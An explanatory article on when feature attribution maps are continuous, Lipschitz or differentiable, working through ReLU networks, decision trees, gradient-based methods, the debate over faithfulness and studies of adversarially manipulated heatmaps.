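# Continuity and Differentiability of Attribution Maps, and Which Attribution Methods Fail Them

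## What it means for an attribution map to be continuous or differentiable

A machine-learning model takes in features, such as the pixels of an image or the entries in a loan application, and returns a number, such as the probability that the image shows a boat or that the borrower will default. A feature attribution method explains a single prediction by giving each feature a score for its part in that number. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, which often give different scores for the same prediction. One way to compare them is to list properties the scores should have and check which methods have them. One such property is continuity, which means that a small change in the input should change the scores only a little. Some researchers also ask for differentiability, which means that the scores have a well-defined rate of change at every input. Whether a method has either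 property depends partly on the model it explains.

### Scores, baselines and completeness

The model f takes an input x = (x1, ..., xd) with d features and outputs a single number, f(x). A classifier with several classes has one such function per class. An attribution map is the function that takes x and returns d scores, one for each feature's importance to f(x). The heatmap for a photograph is the value of this function at a single input, so one heatmap is not enough to determine whether the function jumps.

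Many methods compare x with a second input, the baseline, which stands for absent features and is often all zeros (a black image, for image inputs). In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution relative to a baseline because people who blame something for an outcome implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. They also want the scores to add up to f(x) minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

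*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates both ideas with the model f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), complete scores must add up to 1, and two standard methods both return (1/2, 1/2). Completeness alone would also allow (1, 0) or (5, −4). With the baseline (1, 0), the total is still 1, but only x2 differs from its baseline value, and one of the two methods returns (0, 1).

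Completeness does not restrict how the scores at one input relate to those at nearby inputs. Two made-up rules show this for the same model with positive inputs and the zero baseline. An "even split" gives each feature half of the output, and "winner takes all" gives the whole output to the larger feature, or to x1 in a tie. Both rules are complete. The model's output is 4.02 at both (2.01, 2.00) and (2.00, 2.01). The even split gives scores of (2.01, 2.01) at both inputs, while winner takes all gives (4.02, 0) at the first and (0, 4.02) at the second.

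### Continuous, Lipschitz, differentiable

A map is continuous if small enough changes in the input produce arbitrarily small changes in the scores. The even split is continuous, but winner takes all is not, because two inputs on opposite sides of the line x1 = x2 can be arbitrarily close and still have the whole output assigned to different features.

Continuity is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because the definition doesn't fix how small a change in the input must be to keep the change in the scores small. A map can be continuous even if two features swap scores when the input moves by one billionth, and a user who measures features to three decimals couldn't distinguish that from a jump. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast the scores can change. It is the largest ratio of change in the scores to change in the input, so if it is a finite number K, moving the input by 0.01 moves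 the scores by at most 0.01·K. A map with a finite Lipschitz constant is therefore continuous. The same constant can be defined for the model, using its output in place of the scores. A differentiable map has a derivative at every point, so it has no corners or jumps.

Functions of one variable are enough to show that these properties differ:

- √z on the interval from 0 to 1 is continuous but has no finite Lipschitz constant. Between 0 and 0.0001 it rises by 0.01, a ratio of 100; between 0 and 0.000001 the ratio is 1,000, and so on without end.
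- |z| has Lipschitz constant 1 but a corner at 0, so it is not differentiable there.
- z² on the interval from −1 to 1 is differentiable, with Lipschitz constant 2.

The interval matters in the last case because the slope of z² grows without limit on the whole number line, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists there. Differentiability therefore implies the Lipschitz property only when the derivatives stay bounded, as continuous derivatives do on a closed, bounded region.

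The Lipschitz condition can also hold near some inputs and fail near others. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) defines a local version, which covers a ball of chosen radius around one input, and a global version, which covers all inputs. Winner takes all satisfies the local version in a small ball around (3, 1).

### Nearly equivalent inputs, nearly equivalent explanations

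An early statement of the requirement comes from Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. If two data points are nearly equivalent, they write, the explanations of the two predictions should be nearly equivalent too. To measure how far a method falls short, they look for the largest value, over all pairs of different inputs x and x′, of

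‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

where R is the attribution map. The top is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes in the individual scores. The bottom is the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between the inputs. For winner takes all, the pair of inputs above gives 8.04 / 0.0141, or about 569. A pair ten times closer together gives about 5,660. When a map jumps, the ratio has no largest value.

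This ratio is a Lipschitz constant that uses one kind of distance for the scores and another for the inputs. It therefore tests for more than the word "continuity" implies, because a map shaped like √z would fail it despite having no jumps.

The ratio also depends on units, so recording an income in cents instead of dollars changes the result. Relative measures avoid this. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), a study of attributions for a model's uncertainty, adapts a measure called Relative Input Stability, which divides the relative change in the scores by the relative change in the input. The original measure compares only inputs that the model puts in the same class, while the 2026 version compares only inputs with nearly the same estimated uncertainty. This condition is arguably closer to "nearly equivalent" than distance alone, since a model can treat two neighbouring inputs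 very differently. The study draws 50 perturbations of each input and keeps those that meet the condition. Fifty samples can easily miss a jump, so a low value is evidence of smooth behaviour near that input but does not prove continuity, which has to be proved from the method's formula.

### Models with kinks and models with jumps

Montavon and colleagues assume that f itself is continuous. They need this assumption because, under completeness, if the output jumps while the baseline stays fixed, the sum of the scores must also jump, and so at least one score jumps. The two most common kinds of model differ in whether they are continuous.

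Most neural networks alternate weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function. A popular choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is continuous and piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into finitely many regions and the network is a linear function (plus a constant) on each. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows this by noting that a single ReLU neuron is continuous and piecewise linear, with two regions, and that adding such functions or feeding one into another gives functions of the same type. Conversely, any continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some ReLU network. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) points out that networks with convolutional layers and skip connections are also piecewise linear,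 because those operations are linear. Since a ReLU network has finitely many slopes, the steepest one gives it a finite Lipschitz constant.

The gradient of a ReLU network, the list of its slopes with respect to each feature, is constant within each region but can jump at the border between two regions. A point where it jumps is called a kink. ReLU itself has a kink at z = 0. Between z = −0.001 and z = 0.001, its output rises by only 0.001, while its slope goes from 0 to 1. So a continuous model can have a discontinuous gradient, and an attribution map built on that gradient may have the same jumps.

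Almost every input is also close to a kink. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) define the borders between linear regions as the points where the gradient is not continuous. They proved that in a network with random starting weights, the average distance from a random input to the nearest border is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons. They also trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and measured this distance for 10,000 inputs at various stages of training. The average stayed roughly between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons, which would be between 0.0004 and 0.0015 for a network of 1,000 neurons. These distances don't measure how much the gradient changes across a border, and the change may be slight.

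Softplus, log(1 + exp(βz))/β, is a smooth approximation of ReLU. It differs from ReLU by at most log(2)/β, so a larger β gives a closer fit. Its slope rises continuously from 0 to 1. With β = 100, the slope rises from about 0.007 at z = −0.05 to about 0.993 at z = 0.05. So the gradient of a softplus network is continuous but can still change very fast.

The gradient generally has one fewer derivative than the model. For example, the function max(0, z)² is differentiable, and its slope, 2·max(0, z), is continuous but has a corner at z = 0, so it is not differentiable there. A gradient-based map is differentiable only if the model has second derivatives everywhere.

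Decision trees fail earlier, because the model itself is discontinuous. A tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no questions and returns the value stored at the end of the path, so its output is piecewise constant, meaning that it is flat within each region and jumps at the borders. In an example from *Decision Trees*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, a tree classifies iris flowers by petal width. Flowers with petals up to 0.80 cm wide are in class 0, those above 0.80 cm and up to 1.75 cm are in class 1, and those above 1.75 cm are in class 2. Widths of 1.75 cm and 1.76 cm therefore give different classes, even though 0.81 cm and 1.75 cm give the same one. The slope of such a model is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it does not exist.

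### Continuity in the input and continuity in the model

Attribution scores depend on both the input x and the model f, so Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, write them as φ(x, f). The scores are continuous in the input if, with f fixed, a small enough change in x changes them only slightly. They are continuous in the model if, with x fixed, they stay nearly the same when f is replaced by a model whose outputs are nearly the same everywhere. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, ask whether the distance between two inputs, or between two models, limits the change in the scores.

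An attribution method can be continuous in the model but not in the input, or the reverse. Winner takes all is continuous in the model because if two models differ by at most 0.01 everywhere, their scores differ by at most 0.02 (0.01 from the input and 0.01 from the baseline). But its scores jump as the input crosses the line x1 = x2. The reverse can happen when the score is the slope of a model with one feature. The model sin(1000z)/1000 stays within 0.001 of zero, but its slope at z = 0 is 1, while a model that always returns zero has slope 0. For each of these models, the slope varies continuously with z.

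Two models that compute the same function are at distance zero from each other, so continuity in the model requires that they receive the same scores, even if their internals differ. Sundararajan and colleagues call this requirement implementation invariance, and some attribution methods do not meet it.

The terminology varies between papers. Wang and colleagues use "robustness" for the Lipschitz condition in the input, Lin and colleagues use it for stability under both kinds of change, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau use it for plain continuity in the input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau take their definition from work on recourse, which studies the changes a person could make to alter a model's decision about them. Montavon and colleagues use "continuity" to mean continuity in the input, as do Sarpong and Commey in their July 2026 survey, which collects seventeen axioms for attribution methods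 from several traditions.

| Origin | Axioms |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, from game theory | completeness; symmetry; a zero score for a feature that never matters; linearity |
| Additive explanations | local accuracy; a zero score for a feature at its baseline value; consistency |
| Path methods | two sensitivity axioms; implementation invariance; completeness; linearity; symmetry |
| Layer-by-layer methods | conservation between layers; scores that add up to the change in output |
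| Stability | Lipschitz stability; continuity |

This list includes completeness several times under different names. It has separate entries for Lipschitz stability and continuity, and Sarpong and Commey describe continuity as strictly weaker than Lipschitz stability. The list does not include differentiability.

### The test function

Montavon and colleagues compare attribution methods on a function simple enough to work out by hand, f(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2) with positive inputs. The function is continuous and piecewise linear, with Lipschitz constant 1. It equals x1 where x1 is larger and x2 where x2 is larger, and it has a kink along the diagonal x1 = x2.

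We can compare two inputs on either side of that kink, P = (1.01, 1.00) and Q = (1.00, 1.01), which are 0.014 apart. The output is 1.01 at both, so with the baseline (0, 0), scores that satisfy completeness must add up to 1.01 at each point.

Swapping the two features turns P into Q and leaves f unchanged. A method that treats the features alike and gives the scores (a, b) at P must give (b, a) at Q, so the L1 change is twice the gap between a and b. If the method splits the output equally between the features, the change is zero. If it assigns the whole output to one feature at P, the change is 2.02, and the ratio of Montavon and colleagues is about 143 for this pair. For such a method to be continuous, the gap between a and b must approach zero as P approaches the diagonal.

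The shortcut may fail for methods that work through a network layer by layer, because more than one network computes this function. Montavon and colleagues halve the ReLUs of x1 − x2, x2 − x1 and x1 + x2, add them, and apply a final ReLU. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* has a smaller network, ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). Both networks return 1.01 at P and at Q, and they agree on all positive inputs, but only the larger one handles x1 and x2 in the same way.

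## Why researchers ask for continuity and differentiability

A jump in the scores is not automatically a mistake, so anyone who objects to one needs a reason. Researchers want continuity for several reasons, which don't all support the same requirement. Their reasons for wanting differentiability are more practical, because they want to use the scores in further calculations that involve derivatives.

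Suppose the test function is a lender's score for couples, equal to the larger of their two incomes in units of $100,000. P is then a couple who earn $101,000 and $100,000, and Q is a couple with the same incomes swapped. Both couples score 1.01.

### Like cases, like explanations

One argument for continuity is that explanations should differ only where cases differ in a way that matters. P and Q are the same case for any practical purpose, so a method should give them nearly the same explanation. Winner takes all fails to do this because it credits the whole score to the first partner's income at P and to the second partner's at Q. Montavon and colleagues' rule about "nearly equivalent" data points is a version of this argument.

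A model may treat two similar inputs differently, so many statements of the requirement add a condition on the output, as Relative Input Stability does. Huang, Mezzi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Veil of Similarity*, ask for similar explanations when both the inputs and the outputs are similar. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, want attributions to be unaffected by small input changes that don't change the decision, but to change significantly when an attacker's invisible change flips it.

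### Measurement noise

Recorded incomes, temperatures and pixel values all contain measurement error. The couple want an explanation based on their actual incomes, but the method only receives the recorded ones. If the scores jump within the range of the error, the error alone can change the explanation the couple get.

If each income at P is recorded with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, or $1,000, the recorded incomes are in the wrong order about 24% of the time, and winner takes all then credits the wrong partner. For a couple with exactly equal incomes, it credits each partner half the time, however accurate the records are. Nielsen and colleagues connect stability under small changes with replicability, which means that a second study with new data should reach consistent results.

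The couple need a limit on how much the scores can change over a distance the size of the measurement error. A small Lipschitz constant provides that limit, but continuity alone does not. This argument doesn't quite support requiring continuity, because a jump of 0.001 in the scores would break continuity without doing any harm.

### Evidence in an audit

An auditor who asks why a lender refused someone treats the explanation as evidence about the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the law requires this evidence to be accurate, because the stated reasons must reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. The argument for continuity also assumes that a finding should carry little weight if an immaterial change can reverse it. Winner takes all gives ties to x1, so at Q, a lender who would rather name the first partner's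 income can do so by rounding both incomes to the nearest $10,000, which makes them equal. Several research groups have overturned real heatmaps with changes too small to see.

However, the auditor needs a true explanation, and continuity does not guarantee one. If the lender's rule depends on whether an applicant is 25, an explanation that shifts gradually between 24 and 26 misdescribes the rule. There is also no agreed test of whether an explanation is true. *Navigating Disagreement* points out that the same explanation can count as faithful to the model under one definition and unfaithful under another.

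### What readers infer about nearby cases

People also use an explanation to guess what the model would do on similar inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that an explanation must stay roughly constant around an input to be valid there. They ask for this only near the input, since there is no reason to expect distant inputs to share an explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, goes further and tests whether an explanation is faithful by whether it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

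Winner takes all does poorly here. It attributes the whole score at P to the first partner's income, so a reader would expect a $2,000 raise for the second partner to change nothing, but that raise lifts the score from 1.01 to 1.02. The even split is continuous but not clearly better. It gives the two incomes equal credit, so a reader would expect half of any raise to show up in the score. That is right for the second partner but wrong for the first, whose $2,000 raise counts in full.

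An explanation can also include the limits of where it applies. The rule "Petals up to 0.80 cm wide mean class 0" changes abruptly at 0.80 cm, but it doesn't mislead readers about the flowers on either side. So this argument is only a reason to avoid jumps that readers can't predict from the explanation.

### Training a model on its explanations

The best-known reason for wanting differentiability is that it lets developers train a model to have better explanations. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) did this in *Right for the Right Reasons*, using images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square gave away the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained in the usual way got only 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% for the same kind of network on ordinary digits.

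They then added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = prediction error + λ · Σ (A · ∂/∂x Σ log p)²

The outer sum runs over all pixels of all images, and the inner sum runs over the classes, where p is the probability of each class. A is 1 for pixels a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The full loss also has a standard penalty on large weights. With the grey squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary digits.

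Training adjusts the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss, so the penalty needs a derivative with respect to the weights, but not with respect to the input. For example, the ReLU neuron max(0, w·x), with w positive, has slope w in x when x is positive, so training can reduce the slope by reducing w. The slope jumps from 0 to w at x = 0, but this does not prevent training. Ross and colleagues used ReLU networks, but found slightly more stable results when they penalised the sum over all classes instead of the predicted class alone. They suggest that discontinuities near the decision boundary may be the reason.

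*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to any differentiable penalty on the scores. One such penalty adds up the absolute differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels. The absolute value has a corner at zero, so "differentiable" here means differentiable almost everywhere. The resulting smoothness also differs from continuity, because the penalty compares neighbouring pixels within one image, not neighbouring images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the penalty more than doubled accuracy under heavy noise but cut accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. A weaker penalty, limited to a loss of one percentage point on clean images, still modestly improved accuracy under noise.

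More recent results are less encouraging. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added misleading cues, such as a coloured square in the corner. Penalties on the gradient moved up to 14 percentage points more of the attribution onto the clothes, on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies that showed only the clothes, which needs no derivative of an explanation, improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a good measure can stop being good when people optimise for it. The model learned to produce better-looking explanations without changing its behaviour as much.

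### Interactions between features

Attribution scores can hide how features work together. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a network with two on/off features whose output is high only when exactly one is on. Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the model's gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, gives the same scores when both features are off as when both are on. The scores therefore don't show that the two features cancel each other out when both are on.

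Their solution is to explain the explanation. If the model is smooth enough, the Integrated Gradients score of feature i is itself a differentiable function of the input, so they apply Integrated Gradients to that score and ask how much feature j contributed to it. For two different features and a zero baseline, the result is

Γij(x) = xi · xj · ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f(αβx)/∂xi∂xj dα dβ

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For f = x1·x2 at (1, 1), the second derivative is 1 and the integral of αβ is 1/4, so the interaction score is 1/4. Each feature's ordinary score is 1/2, of which 1/4 is the interaction and 1/4 remains as the feature's own effect. The four entries (two interactions and two own effects) add up to 1, the total change in output.

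This calculation does require differentiability in the input, and ReLU networks aren't differentiable enough. Their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the formula gives zero for every interaction. The result is zero even for the test function at P and Q, where the effect of each income depends entirely on the other. Janizek and colleagues avoid this by replacing ReLU with softplus after training, but the interaction scores then describe a slightly different model from the one in use.

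### Error bars for the scores

If the inputs have error bars, the scores should have them too. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, use a standard approximation from statistics. Let J be the table of derivatives of every score with respect to every feature. If each feature has an independent error with standard deviation σ, then

Var(scores) ≈ σ² · J · Jᵀ

The diagonal of the result holds the variance of each score. For the even split at P with σ = 0.01, the formula gives each score a standard deviation of 0.005, close to the true value of about 0.004.

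The formula fails badly for winner takes all. The second partner's score at P is 0 and stays at 0 under very small changes, so its derivatives are zero and the formula gives an uncertainty of zero. But the incomes swap order 24% of the time, and the score's true standard deviation is about 0.43. The map is differentiable at P, but its derivative there doesn't account for the jump nearby.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the formula with direct simulation for five attribution methods, using one network that predicts cars' fuel consumption and another that recognises digits. For occlusion, which hides part of the input and records the change in output, the two agreed on both tasks. The plain gradient of the fuel network, which uses ReLU, didn't change under small noise, so the formula and the simulation both gave zero. On the digits, the simulated spread of the gradient-based scores stayed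 equally large however small they made the noise, while the formula predicted that it would shrink. This pattern disappeared when they removed ReLU from the digit network.

Simulation works without derivatives, so differentiability is useful here only for saving computing time. It does so provided that the derivative at the input describes how the map changes over the full range of the error.

### The objection from faithfulness

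Critics of the continuity requirement argue that if the model's reasons change between two inputs, a faithful explanation has to change too. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) criticize experiments that search for similar inputs with different attribution scores and then blame the attribution method. Neural networks can respond very differently to texts or images that people find similar, so the scores may have changed because the model's reasoning did. *ExSum* (2022) says that robustness "generally conflicts with correctness" and gives the example of a decision tree that first splits on one feature. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature go into different branches, which may then use entirely different features.

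Theory partly supports the critics. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, proved for several methods that the smoother the model is locally, the more stable its explanations are guaranteed to be. So for those methods, very unstable scores are a sign of an unstable model. The same inference doesn't work for gradients, because they can jump even when the model has a small Lipschitz constant.

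Defenders of continuity reply that they object to heatmaps that change a lot when the output barely changes. In one experiment, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a bull mastiff almost invisibly. The network's probability for the breed fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient heatmap looked very different.

Ju and colleagues answer that getting the same prediction is little evidence of the same reasoning. With two classes, even random reasoning would give the same label half the time. This is a good answer to experiments that check only the label, but a weaker one to the bull mastiff example, where the probabilities agree to three decimals. Still, an unchanged output doesn't prove that the reasons are the same. The tree's two branches could use different features and both return 0.70. The lender's score is 1.01 at both P and Q, although a different income determines it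 at each point.

A stronger reply is that the model's outputs stay close when two nearby inputs change in the same way. If the model has Lipschitz constant L, then for any change d, however large, f(x + d) and f(x′ + d) differ by at most L times the distance between x and x′. For the test function, L is 1, so the same change to both couples' incomes always leaves their scores within 0.0142 of each other. Setting the first partner's income to zero lowers the score by 0.01 at P and doesn't change it at Q. On this view, the reasons for the score hardly differ between P and Q, so an explanation of what such changes do need not jump.

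The slopes do jump, because at P an extra dollar raises the score only if the first partner earns it, and at Q only if the second partner does. A method that reports slopes is therefore accurate when its output jumps, and so is advice on the cheapest way to raise the score. The reply also doesn't cover discontinuous models, which have no finite L. For a network with a very large L, it rules out jumps but allows very fast changes.

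Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. They imagine an image classifier that relies on the object and, less consistently, on background noise. Someone debugging the model should see the noisy pixels in the explanation. Someone trying to understand the model and the phenomenon it predicts should see only what the model uses consistently in the neighbourhood of the input, and for that purpose the explanation may need to be more stable than the model. Such an explanation summarises many nearby predictions, so it can be accurate about the neighbourhood but wrong about the input at its centre.

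### Why continuity alone proves little

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones, though a map can easily be stable without being faithful at all. For example, a map that returns the same scores for every input is continuous and differentiable, with a Lipschitz constant of zero. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) notes that such a constant explanation minimises its own sensitivity measure, and warns that reducing sensitivity can move an explanation towards this uninformative extreme.

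Completeness excludes the constant map for any model whose output varies, but it doesn't exclude the even split. If a lender ignores the second partner's income, the even split still gives that income half the credit, and does so continuously. Excluding the even split requires another rule, such as a zero score for features that never affect the output. Montavon and colleagues pair continuity with a test they call selectivity, which removes the features with the highest scores one after another and measures how fast the output falls.

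*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* found something close to the constant map when it scored the eleven features of a wine dataset for their part in a model's uncertainty. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by random sampling, gave the most stable scores under small input changes. But when the researchers repeated the calculation on the same wine with new random numbers, the ranking of the features was almost unrelated to the previous one, with a correlation of about 0.01. The scores were also spread almost evenly over the features, with an entropy of 2.38, where eleven equal scores would give 2.40. Evenness can't be the whole reason for SHAP's stability, because LIME, another sampling method, spread its scores nearly as evenly and was the least stable.

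## Gradients and gradient times input in ReLU networks

The simplest attribution method scores each feature by the model's slope with respect to that feature, so its attribution map is the gradient. Two other popular methods, gradient times input and Grad-CAM, also use gradients. In a ReLU network, these gradients are constant within each linear region and change abruptly at its borders, so the scores usually jump there too.

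### The gradient on the test function

Only the larger feature affects the output, so the gradient is (1, 0) at P and (0, 1) at Q. The scores change by 2 in total over a distance of 0.0141, a ratio of about 141, which grows without limit as such pairs get closer. Moving from P to (5, 1), nearly 300 times as far, doesn't change the scores. Montavon and colleagues use a variant called sensitivity analysis, which squares each component of the gradient. It gives the same scores here because 0 and 1 are their own squares.

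The model's Lipschitz constant L limits the size of jumps in the gradient but doesn't prevent them. No gradient is longer than L, so two gradients differ by at most 2L. Wang and colleagues state a stronger theorem for ReLU networks, that if a model has local Lipschitz constant L, the local Lipschitz constant of its gradient map is at most proportional to L. The test function is a counterexample, because its L is 1 but its gradient map has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ball that crosses the diagonal.

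The gradient does not exist on the diagonal, but software still returns one, usually by treating the slope of ReLU at zero as 0. With that convention, Montavon and colleagues' network for the test function gives (0.5, 0.5) at the input (1, 1), while the smaller network gives (0, 1). Away from the diagonal, both networks give the same gradient, because it depends only on the function they compute.

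### Multiplying by the input

The gradient doesn't measure how large the output is. On the test function, its two scores add up to 1 whether the couple earn $100,000 or $10 million. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. In a ReLU network without biases (the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums), doubling the input doubles the output, and the products add up exactly to f(x).

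Away from the diagonal, this is the winner-takes-all rule. The scores are (1.01, 0) at P and (0, 1.01) at Q, and the ratio is about 143. The jump also grows with the inputs. If a couple earns $1,010,000 and $1,000,000, swapping the incomes moves 10.1 from one partner's score to the other's, while the gradient still moves by 1.

Biases can make the jump much larger than the output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give the example of a single neuron with a bias of −10, which computes max(0, x − 10):

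| x | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input | Share of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.999 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 10.001 | −10 |

The score of x jumps from 0 to just over 10 while the output rises only slightly above zero. The bias's share of −10 makes the scores add up to the output, but a heatmap of the input features doesn't show that share. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues propose, gives x a score of 0.001.

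At any kink, a feature's gradient-times-input score jumps by the change in the gradient times the feature's value, so the jump depends on where the feature's scale has its zero. For the neuron max(0, x − 10), the score jumps from 0 to 10 at x = 10. If we record the feature as u = x − 10 instead, the neuron becomes max(0, u) and the score is also max(0, u), which is continuous. The plain gradient jumps from 0 to 1 on either scale.

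Removing all biases from a network makes the scores add up to the output, which is continuous, so their total cannot jump, but individual scores still can. The test function has no biases, and where its scores jump, one feature's score rises by as much as the other's falls.

### The sliding digit

Montavon and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a trained network. They moved an image of a handwritten "2" from left to right across the input of a convolutional network and explained the output for the class "2" at each position. They tracked the sum of the scores in each quarter of the image.

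The output varied relatively little along the way, but the totals from sensitivity analysis and gradient times input varied strongly. Summing over many pixels should cancel some of the noise, so the scores of individual pixels probably varied even more. Deep Taylor LRP, a layer-by-layer method, gave reasonably continuous curves on the same images.

Some of the movement is correct, since the credit should follow the digit from the left half of the image to the right. The comparison with deep Taylor LRP is therefore more informative than the amount of variation alone. A series of positions also can't distinguish a jump from a very steep change.

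### Heatmaps that change when the image barely does

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested how much an imperceptible change to a photograph could alter its heatmap. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly, and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, they counted how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

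For all three methods, random noise of this size left on average less than 30% of them in place. Changes chosen to disrupt the heatmap had a much larger effect, without altering the predicted label or significantly altering the network's confidence. In one case the focus of the heatmap moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

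The figure for random noise makes its effect look larger than it is. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the heatmaps. Membership of the top 1,000 is discontinuous, because a pixel can drop out after a tiny change in its score. The shift in the heatmap's focus is stronger evidence, since it would mislead someone who looked only at the general picture.

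In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went further and chose the new heatmap in advance. In each trial they picked two random ImageNet photographs and altered one so that its heatmap would match the other's. They did this for 100 images with each of six attribution methods on the VGG-16 network. For example, they gave a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat. They also produced a heatmap that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

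The altered heatmaps closely resembled their targets, and the altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's outputs was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results. The six methods included Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which use more than the gradient at the input, so jumps in the gradient at a single point probably don't fully explain the results.

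Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the attribution methods are broken. The gradient is a correct measure of the network's slopes at both the original and the altered image, and those slopes differ. This is a good defence of the gradient as a measure of slopes, but it is less help to a doctor who reads the heatmap as the reason for a diagnosis and plans a biopsy around it.

They also checked whether the heatmaps were unstable only because the predictions were. For 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, they compared the direction of change that most affects the heatmap with the direction that most affects the prediction. The two were roughly perpendicular, so a change can rearrange a network's heatmap while barely affecting its prediction.

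### Curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues explain these results through the geometry of level sets. A level set contains all inputs with the same output, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the gradient turns sharply as the input moves along a level set, the level set must curve sharply.

The level set where the test function equals 1.01 has two straight arms that meet at a right angle at (1.01, 1.01). On one arm x1 is 1.01 and x2 is smaller, and on the other x2 is 1.01 and x1 is smaller. P and Q lie on different arms, each 0.01 from the corner. The gradient keeps its direction along each arm and turns by 90 degrees at the corner, where the curvature is infinite.

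Softplus rounds off such corners, and for softplus networks Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on how far the gradient can turn:

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ · D(p, q) ≤ β · C · D(p, q)

n is the gradient scaled to length 1, p and q are nearby inputs on the same level set, and D is the distance between them along that set. λ is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, β sets how closely softplus follows ReLU, and C depends on the network's weights. The bound holds only if the gradient's length stays above some minimum. As β grows, the network approaches a ReLU network and the bound becomes useless.

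The path between two inputs along a curved level set can be much longer than the straight line between them. Two photographs that look identical can therefore be far apart in the sense of the theorem and have very different gradients.

Ghorbani and colleagues add an argument about the number of features. For a smooth model, a small input change δ alters the gradient by about H·δ, where H is the table of second derivatives. In a model with one neuron, g(w·x), each score changes by the fraction

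(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If each feature moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1 with 10,000 equal weights, that sum is 100, so w·δ can be large even when each change is too small to see. This fits the finding that heatmaps were more stable on CIFAR-10, whose images have far fewer pixels.

However, the fraction is the same for every feature, so in the one-neuron model it only makes the whole map stronger or weaker. This effect disappears when the scores are rescaled to add up to 1, as they were in the experiments. A network can rearrange a heatmap only if it has at least two neurons with different weights, as the test function does, so that the balance between them can shift.

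Later researchers have mostly accepted the link to curvature and tried to reduce the curvature. Wang and colleagues found that a change designed to disrupt one attribution method was less likely to disrupt others when the model was smoother. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead guarantees that no change within a given radius of the image can alter the certified map.

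Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that the stability of heatmaps depends heavily on how the network is trained. Networks trained with a larger learning rate, and so with bigger steps, tended to have lower curvature and more stable gradients, with almost no extra computation. Penalising curvature directly gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as long.

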